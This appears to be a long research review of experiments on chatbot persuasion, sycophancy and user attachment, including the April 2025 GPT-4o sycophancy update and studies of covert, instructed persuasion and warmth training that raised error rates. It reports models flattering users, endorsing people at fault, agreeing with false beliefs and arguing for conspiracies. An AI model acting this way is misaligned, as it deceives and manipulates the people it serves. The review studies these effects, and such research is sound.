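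A chatbot's claims do not have to be true to persuade people. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of argument changed participants' beliefs, but telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Participants found the model more collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy, and trusted AI more afterwards. If social treatment made chatbots persuasive, arguing for the conspiracy should have had a clear advantage, but the experiments found none. Arguing against it produced, if anything, more of the very large changes in belief.

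### Models against debaters

Results for political opinions are similar. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than a written message from the same model, and one with GPT-4.5 did so 52% more. The written message alone therefore had about two thirds of the effect. Rapport that depends on an exchange can explain at most the remaining third, and part of that third has a simpler explanation, which is that in a conversation the model can answer the user's own objections. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring was much more persuasive than a single generic message.

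In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared language models with skilled people. Participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a human, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. The models moved opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and by 5.6 points more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament. They also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6.

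The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers also slowed the AI down. One version waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words, as the debaters did, instead of replying almost at once with nearly 300. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval -1.7 to 1.6).

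Participants rated this slower version 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, yet it persuaded them less. Their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points. But they also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6 or 7 points, so the change damaged rapport as well as the flow of information.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the factual claims in each conversation. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims, compared with 37 for the normal version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, there was no significant difference between AI and humans. The 89% comes from group averages, which hide most of the variation between individuals, and the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random.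 Still, the pattern also held among the human persuaders, who were no more persuasive in the 71% of conversations where they said they had relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so people who are persuaded by information are not necessarily better informed. Users may take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. That response would be mindless but not social, since a long printed leaflet could have the same effect.

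### What people do with an AI label

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval of about -2 to 2. The label also did not change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot.

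The label told people almost nothing new, so this result isn't strong evidence against the social route. In every group, 98% to 99% knew that they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one. For regulators, the result suggests that requiring chatbots to identify themselves will do little to limit their influence when users already know what they are. To test the social route, researchers need participants who would believe that their partner is human if they saw no label.

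Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, ran such a test with 955 people. A model argued against each person's belief with facts and evidence, and the researchers described it as either an AI tool or a human expert. Belief fell under both descriptions, and the size of the drop did not differ significantly. If about half of the participants got each description, the experiment would probably have detected even a fairly small difference, of about d = 0.18.

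Other experiments have found differences, but in opposite directions. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots persuade people *despite* seeming to be AI. As the social route predicts, the 554 participants gave up more of their belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories when they thought they were talking to a human, according to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*.

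*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which a chat partner was more persuasive when people thought it was an AI. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they came from another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI was harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in arguing with an AI.

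If he is right, a chatbot can be more persuasive *because* people do not treat it as they would a person, which is the reverse of what CASA would suggest. An argument between two people is partly a social contest, in which each wants to change the other's mind and neither wants to give way. A user who does not feel this rivalry with a chatbot may listen more openly. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports related experiments in which people were more receptive to opposing political views, and less hostile towards the other side, when they thought an AI had written the message.

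The conflict with Ballot and colleagues may come from the difference in topic. Few people care much about when they exercise, while someone with a health worry may want an adviser who can be held responsible. A label could also make the speaker less credible and the listener less argumentative at the same time, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. That would fit the results of Boissin and colleagues and of *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). To find out, researchers would have to measure credibility and counterargument separately on both kinds of topic.

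In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling AI-generated images did reduce people's belief in the claims the images implied, by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. But a label on an image bears on the evidence itself, because it means that a camera may never have recorded the event. Learning that an AI wrote an argument for a tax, however, doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

### Knowing what the chatbot wants

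In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, a third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which specified the side it would argue for and the method it would use, and told it to hide its aim. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. The chatbot had no information about what each participant had seen, so it did not argue any less well with this group.

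The number of arguments alone cannot explain this result, because what people thought of the chatbot's motives changed how far they accepted what it told them. They also rated the chatbot about 5 points colder and said they had argued back more. But distrusting a motive doesn't have to be a social response. A buyer who learns that a manufacturer owns a car magazine will discount the magazine's reviews without regarding it as a person. Someone who knows that an advocate picked the evidence has good reason to suspect that other evidence exists.

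Disclosing the aim does not always weaken persuasion. In *Just the facts*, disclosure did not remove the effect on conspiracy beliefs, perhaps because participants thought correcting a false belief was a fair aim. They also learned only that the AI was meant to change their minds, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants learned that it had been instructed to hide this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's design cannot show which part of the disclosure mattered.

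General warnings may also help. In two studies with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short notice that developers and others can instruct chatbots to persuade. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a strong warning about political bias made people rate a model as less persuasive (d = -0.31) but lowered their general trust in AI chatbots only slightly (d = -0.10). People seem able to become wary of one conversation without losing much trust in chatbots generally.

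### Warmer and more human-like speakers

Experiments that change the speaker's manner test more directly whether social treatment makes chatbots persuasive. Boissin and colleagues also varied whether the model used a human-like conversational tone, and again found no significant difference in how much belief fell. But their model could always offer evidence, so the experiment shows only that the tone added little to good arguments.

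Voice is another social cue. The Stanford experiments found that people gave more weight to praise from a computer with a man's voice. *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век, describes a study in which an AI phoned about 4,300 Americans and tried to change their political views. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive. This does not refute the Stanford finding, which concerned praise and technical knowledge, but the newer study's sample was about a hundred times larger.

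Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, studied human-like cues in health advice. They showed 536 people in China a video in which a virtual presenter explained the risks of poor sleep. One version had a stylised cartoon woman who stood fairly still. The other had a realistic woman who gestured, greeted the viewer and introduced herself as an AI. Both gave the same advice under a permanent "AI-generated" label.

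The realistic presenter greatly increased social presence (r = 0.475, or a d of about 1.1). So an AI label does not stop social cues from working, which supports CASA in a cue comparison.

The effect on trust in the information is harder to interpret. Huo and colleagues report a direct effect close to zero (-0.04, 95% interval -0.20 to 0.11), along with a positive indirect effect of 0.20 that runs through social presence and then through the presenter's credibility. It would be easy to read the first figure as showing that the realistic presenter earned no extra trust. But a direct effect is only what remains after the analysis has taken out the part that runs through other measures:

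$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{indirect effects}$$

The results are therefore compatible with social presence increasing trust, but they do not establish that it did. Participants rated presence, credibility and trust in the same questionnaire, and someone in a generous mood would rate all three highly. The researchers randomly assigned the presenters but could not randomly assign how present they felt to participants, so the experiment does not show that presence caused the trust. The realistic version was also 28 seconds longer, and the study measured what people said they would do about their sleep, not what they did.

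### Eight weeks with the same chatbot

Most persuasion experiments last a few minutes, so users have little time to grow attached to the chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot. A third group had the unmodified chatbot until a single conversation at the end, in which it openly tried to persuade them.

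Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison would put the covert effect between roughly -0.05 and 0.12 standard deviations, so it may have been zero.

This is good evidence against the fear that a familiar assistant can change its users' politics through occasional remarks, but much weaker evidence about whether rapport makes a chatbot persuasive. The chatbot could argue only when the subject arose, and many people may rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Users who trusted it may have kept their opinions because they seldom heard its arguments. The covert and open arguments also differed in how concentrated they were, as well as in whether the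 user knew about them.

The 21 points do not show that persuasion works without rapport, either, because the people in that group had already used a chatbot for eight weeks before it openly argued with them. If familiarity makes a chatbot more persuasive, their result includes that effect. Nobody had the same conversation on the first day, so the experiment cannot show what the eight weeks added. A direct test would have the chatbot openly argue with half of the participants on the first day and with the rest after eight weeks, and would measure how close they felt to it beforehand.

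*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) finds that some people stayed close to their first opinion even after hearing AI arguments several times. Those who were easier to persuade tended to trust language models more and to be more agreeable and extraverted, which hints at a social route to persuasion. They also tended to enjoy thinking hard, which fits persuasion through information.

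Rapport might matter more for whether people hear a chatbot's arguments than for whether they accept them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Researchers pay participants to receive the message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, and a typical conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, people can close the window. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in experiments have not appeared in the real world. People's freedom to leave is one plausible reason. A chatbot that people enjoy talking to would have more chances to persuade them, even if liking it did not make any single argument more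 convincing.

### Donations, money and personal advice

Facts may change people's opinions on policy unusually easily, because most people have not thought much about policy. Their views about politicians seem to move less. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes conversations of about six minutes that shifted support for American presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100.

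Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed human canvassers at charity fundraising, even though fundraising depends more on feeling and one would expect people to have an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. The canvassers and the model each tried by text to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the gap of 14.7 pence is estimated much more precisely.

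The experiment cannot show whether donors gave because of the facts or because of the model's manner, since no version of the model gave the same facts coldly. The researchers had told the model to explain concretely what a donation achieves. But donors also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, and rated it higher on all fourteen questions about how it had persuaded them. These ratings may reflect a general sense of having been convinced. The donations are consistent with people's lower generosity towards machines, because the money went to children.

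Opinions may be a poor guide to actions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) for the finding that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that information-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to act politically. Social treatment may therefore matter more for getting people to act than for changing their opinions.

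Neither kind of persuasion lasted well. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months, when people decided what to do with a new £1.

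A chatbot's financial advice can have a large effect even when it is bad. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that recommended the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that recommended the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Advice from humans, who earned money for succeeding, had less effect. The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. That contrasts with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result, perhaps because people already expect a bank to promote its own products, or because many could not tell on their own which fund was better.

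For more personal decisions, the two routes are hard to separate. UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than people about choices such as becoming vegan. It wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands. It also agreed with users more often, used more pleasantries, and was more pleasant to talk to. Any of these differences could explain its success.

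Social treatment should make chatbots most persuasive when they advise on personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner or change career. These decisions depend partly on values, which facts can't settle, and users may care whether the adviser seems to understand them. An experimenter could have a model give the same recommendation in a warm or neutral style, with or without reasons, and check some weeks later whether people had followed it. If warmth mattered only when the model gave no reasons, users would be relying on it as a substitute for evidence. If it mattered equally in both cases, liking the speaker would influence users regardless of whether they were given reasons. This effect may be small, and researchers would need nearly 1,600 people for each style to reliably detect a difference of d = 0.1.

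## Flattery by computers and by language models

An adviser can win people over by praising them or agreeing with them, regardless of how good its advice is. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether praise from a computer works even when people know it is empty. Their 41 participants worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received either "sincere" praise, praise they knew had nothing to do with their performance, or generic feedback.

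Compared with those who received generic feedback, flattered participants were in a better mood, thought they had done better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more favourably. Sincere praise had much the same effects.

Praise usually carries information. A student who gets a high mark is pleased to learn that she did well, which doesn't show that she treats the exam paper as a person. But the flattered participants learned nothing about their performance, so information can't explain why they felt better. They seem to have responded mindlessly to praise that they would have said meant nothing.

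Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from computers can have the same general effects as flattery from humans. But their study had no human flatterer for comparison, and with groups of about 14 people, it could reliably detect only differences above about d = 1.1. It is also uncertain whether sincere and empty praise had similar effects, because the margin of error on that comparison is about 0.75 either way. Nor did any group receive praise from a source without social cues, such as compliments drawn from a shuffled pack of cards. If that praise had cheered people up just as much, the result would be little evidence of how they treat computers.

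Flattery from humans can also influence people who know it is insincere. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* summarises research by Chan and Sengupta (2010), in which flattery left a favourable "implicit" attitude even in people who had consciously corrected for it. With computers, the effect may depend on the user's experience, since the later experiment that Johnson and Gardner report found it only in experienced users.

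### From ratings to flattery

Fogg and Nass had to write the compliments into their program, but language models learn to flatter during training, partly because people prefer answers that flatter them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training steps. The company starts with a model that can predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. The model then answers many prompts, "reward signals" score the answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

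To turn people's preferences into a score, developers commonly show raters two answers, A and B, and ask which is better. They then fit a reward r to each answer so that

$$P(\text{rater prefers } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose that two answers are equally accurate but A compliments the user, and that raters choose A 55% of the time. The reward for A is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, training that fully optimises the reward multiplies the odds of A over B by

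$$e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, the odds of the flattering answer rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that initially gave each answer half the time would now give the flattering one 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a slight bias among raters can become a strong tendency in a model.

This can happen even if raters don't enjoy compliments, because they may think an answer is more accurate when it matches what they already believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) attributes chatbots' agreeableness partly to this kind of training. In its example, a user asks whether films are getting longer or whether it is just their impression. The chatbot is likely to confirm the impression, and would probably do the same if the user asked whether films were getting shorter.

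### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

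The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' feedback probably made the problem worse because it can favour agreeable answers.

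Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But it did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release.

This account shows that users' approval can hide a fault that experts notice, but it isn't an experiment. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no results for a model trained without the thumbs signal. Users' reactions after the release also contributed to the decision to withdraw the update, so not all of them enjoyed the flattery. Users may like each flattering answer but object once the pattern becomes obvious.

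### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often eleven models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. One of the three sets of messages they used contained 3,027 general requests for advice. Humans endorsed 39% of the actions in this set, and the researchers reported that the models' rate was 48% higher. They seem to mean 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%.

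Another set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them. Developers have since replaced these models, so current rates may differ.

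Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum. They did not know the forum's verdict, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what that person had done. In the third, participants talked with a model for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic replies in points on seven-point scales.

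| Response | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style (804 people) | Imagined dispute, AI or human label (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | -1.34 | -1.04 | -0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
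| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. These messages are better evidence than the ratings because they show what people did, although the other person was imaginary.

These figures compare endorsement with criticism. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the second model as critical but polite. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from agreement making them less willing. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often took neutrality as approval. A group that received no reply would have helped to separate the two effects.

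### A friendly manner and an AI label

CASA predicts that agreement will have more influence when it comes with other social cues. Cheng and colleagues tested this in their first experiment by writing some replies in a warm, informal, human-like style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. The style did not significantly affect how right participants thought they were or how much they wanted to repair the relationship, and it did not significantly change the effect of sycophantic replies on either.

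If anything, warmth made agreement less effective at winning trust. The sycophantic replies increased trust in the model's integrity by 0.61 points, but the warm style appears to have removed most of this gain (interaction = -0.57). The 95% interval for the interaction barely excludes zero, so the finding needs replication.

Participants thought less of a reply when they were told it came from an AI. Replies labelled as human scored 0.64 points higher for quality and 1.09 points higher for trust in the adviser's integrity, and participants were more willing to return to an adviser labelled as human. But the label did not significantly change how far the replies shifted their views of the dispute, although the experiment could have missed a change of nearly half a point, or about a third of the effect. An AI label therefore seems to offer people little protection from a sycophantic model,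 even though it lowers their trust in the model.

Participants' views of the adviser's objectivity seem to have mattered more. Agreement had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser more objective, and people often described the sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest". The researchers did not assign these perceptions at random, so participants may have thought the adviser objective because they liked its advice.

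### Facts and validation in political conversations

Agreement and praise usually come together, so it is hard to tell which of them changes people's minds. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total and separated the two in the last one (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*.

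In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to validate the participant's view and another to question it, and gave a third no special instructions. A control group talked to the model about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and three other issues: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In the third experiment, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots gave facts about the issue, while others only validated or challenged the participant.

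The agreeing chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeing ones had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose to use them. After talking to them, people rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

Participants generally saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. People often judge human sources the same way, so this doesn't show that they regard the chatbot as a social partner.

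In the third experiment, one-sided facts caused most of the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation caused people's enjoyment. This fits the experiments on persuasion, in which evidence mattered more than rapport. It also fits Fogg and Nass's result that empty praise improved participants' mood and their opinion of the computer. Flattery may mainly affect whether people want to keep talking to a chatbot, while the facts the chatbot selects may mainly affect what they believe afterwards.

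Sycophantic advice does not always entrench people's views. Human Progress quotes the abstract of a study in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings with advice from a language model. The model used flattering language and mostly offered considerations that favoured the user's first inclination. Its advice still moved people away from that inclination on average, which most of the experts the researchers surveyed had not expected, possibly because even slanted advice can include an objection the user had not thought of. The chatbots that Rathje and colleagues instructed to validate people may have left out more opposing considerations.

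### When users notice

When a chatbot agrees with a user, adding praise can backfire if it makes the agreement look calculated. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 Americans discussed driverless cars with a version of GPT-4o for about six minutes. The chatbot either adopted the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and either complimented the participant or stayed neutral.

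| Chatbot's position | Authenticity with compliments (1 to 7) | Authenticity with a neutral manner (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the participant's view | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Presents both sides | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Compliments made the agreeing chatbot seem less authentic and the balanced one more authentic. Sun and Wang conclude that a chatbot that agrees in a neutral manner could manipulate people into trusting it too much. This would be harder to notice than flattery. Their conclusion is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding on warmth and trust.

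The evidence is weak, however. The interaction is significant (p = 0.033), but judging by the standard errors, neither of the two gaps that produce it is clearly different from zero on its own. Participants also rated the complimentary chatbots as barely more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81), perhaps because agreement already sounds like a compliment. The conversations did not significantly change opinions of driverless cars overall.

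In written comments, 26 participants who had talked to the agreeing, complimentary chatbot were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". Others took the agreement at face value. A man who had talked to the neutral, agreeing chatbot thought it agreed because he was making good points, not because it was programmed to. Both reactions are social in a loose sense, since people react to human flatterers in the same two ways.

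People may notice that a model is sycophantic and still follow its answers. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) describes 16 participants who used a sycophantic model, and followed its answers, throughout a three-part task without access to the correct answers. Fifteen of them said its answers were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 blamed its tendency to agree with them. The group is very small, and participants may have followed the answers only because they were in an experiment. Some also blamed the customised model or the prompt the researchers had told them to enter, and said they would happily use the ordinary version of ChatGPT.

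### Training a model to be warm

Cheng and colleagues' experiment controlled what the replies said and found that a warm style did little to make sycophantic replies more influential. But training a model to sound warm can also change what it says. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) showed this with GPT-4o and four smaller models.

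Researchers took 3,667 model responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained language models on the rewritten responses and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models gave wrong answers more often in all four areas, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medicine (8.6 points) and smallest for general knowledge (4.9).

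The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. In one example, a user who feels low says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

Any retraining might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same responses. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so they had not become less capable overall. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap in error rates only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent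 effect.

The researchers suggest that models learn from human writing in which people soften the truth to stay on good terms, or from raters who prefer warmth to correctness. Either could explain why changing the models' style also affected the accuracy of their answers. However, warm and cold responses may differ in more than warmth, and the researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect. Companies with more elaborate training may avoid it, for example by including responses that disagree kindly.

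Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not users, so their results do not show that people respond socially to warmth. But they suggest how a social cue could affect users indirectly. A company may make its chatbot warmer because customers like warmth, and the chatbot may then agree with more of their mistakes. Those customers would be worse informed even if the friendly tone itself did not influence their beliefs.

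### Social cue or welcome confirmation?

Flattery could work because people respond to a chatbot's approval as they would to a person's. Or people may like having their views confirmed by any source, even a newspaper or a horoscope. Most experiments on sycophantic models cannot separate these explanations, because the confirmation always comes from a chatbot.

Confirmation can mislead people without any social response. Suppose that a frank adviser sides with 70% of people who are in the right and 30% of people who are in the wrong. Someone who thinks they have an even chance of being right should update their odds as follows when the adviser agrees:

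$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 2.3$$

This makes them 70% confident. A sycophantic model that agrees with 95% of people in each group gives them no information, so their confidence should stay at 50%. If they mistake it for a frank adviser, they will move to 70% anyway, because they have misjudged how independent it is. This could explain why agreement had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective, and why neither warmth nor an AI label made much difference.

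It doesn't explain why praise that people know to be empty improves their mood. CASA explains this better, but so far the evidence comes from 41 people using a text-based computer. An experimenter could repeat the test with a language model by telling participants, truthfully, that a random draw decides whether it compliments them. Another group would see the same compliments, also drawn at random, on a plain page with no conversation. If the model's compliments improved people's mood more than those on the page, they would have an effect beyond the pleasure of reading something nice.

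Experimenters could also vary whom the chatbot addresses. Some participants would state an opinion, and the chatbot would agree and praise them. Others would read the same reply addressed to a stranger who shared their opinion. Both groups would see their view confirmed, but only the first would be praised. If certainty rose equally in both groups, confirmation would be enough to explain the rise. If the first group also liked the chatbot more than the second did, or chose to use it again more often, the personal praise would probably be the reason.

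Researchers could apply this to people's beliefs about their own conduct by giving them the same verdict on a quarrel from a chatbot, a table of how a hundred strangers had voted, or a printed etiquette guide. They would need to check that participants thought the three sources equally reliable, since a hundred votes may deserve more weight than one chatbot. For each source, they would have to give some participants a critical verdict and others an endorsement, to show whether endorsement has an extra effect when it comes from the chatbot. They would need about 350 people for each combination of source and verdict to reliably detect an extra effect of 0.3 standard deviations over one of the other sources.

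## Attachment and dependence over weeks of use

People who have just talked to a flattering chatbot often say they would use it again, but that doesn't show whether they would become attached to it. The Stanford experiments have the same limitation, because each participant used the computer for only one laboratory session. Over a month, someone who rated the tutor kindly might have grown fond of it, become bored with it, or stayed polite without caring about it. CASA does not predict which, because people are polite to strangers as well as to friends.

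Most research on AI companions still observes users at only one point in time, according to RC Trust's *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (2026). However, several trials have now followed users for weeks, and they suggest that a chatbot's social manner helps explain emotional attachment but matters less for other kinds of dependence.

### Attachment, habit and reliance

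Emotional attachment makes a user sad to lose a chatbot. Habit makes them open it every morning without really deciding to, and reliance on its judgement makes them follow its advice without checking it. A programmer who asks a model about every bug may rely on it heavily without being fond of it, and someone who loves a companion app may never take its advice.

Researchers usually measure attachment by asking people how sad they feel when a conversation ends. To measure habit, they can count messages or check whether people keep using a chatbot after the researchers stop paying them. Reliance on a chatbot's judgement is easiest to measure when the chatbot can be wrong, because researchers can count how often people accept its mistakes. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) points out that emotional support has no such test, because someone would have to decide how much support from an AI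 is too much. It proposes looking for use that is compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, scores attachment separately from dependence. A user who calls the AI "buddy" or exchanges a hundred messages with it does not count as dependent if they still function well without it. Young adults interviewed for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) associated dependence with constant use, handing tasks over to the chatbot, and losing confidence in their own abilities, none of which requires affection for the chatbot.

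Even people who seek out companion apps often use them in moderation. In a survey of 404 regular users, reported in MIT Media Lab's *Supportive? Addictive? Abusive?*, only 15% used the apps every day, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour.

### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. These conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

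Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, but this may be because lonely people had more time or reason to talk to it. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether a month of daily conversations is better or worse than none. The 981 participants were fewer than 40% of those who enrolled, partly because the researchers excluded people who missed too many daily conversations. People who found it easy to do without the chatbot are therefore probably under-represented.

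*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the same trial to examine whom people wanted to talk to about personal issues. Participants could choose an AI, a human, both or neither.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
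| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

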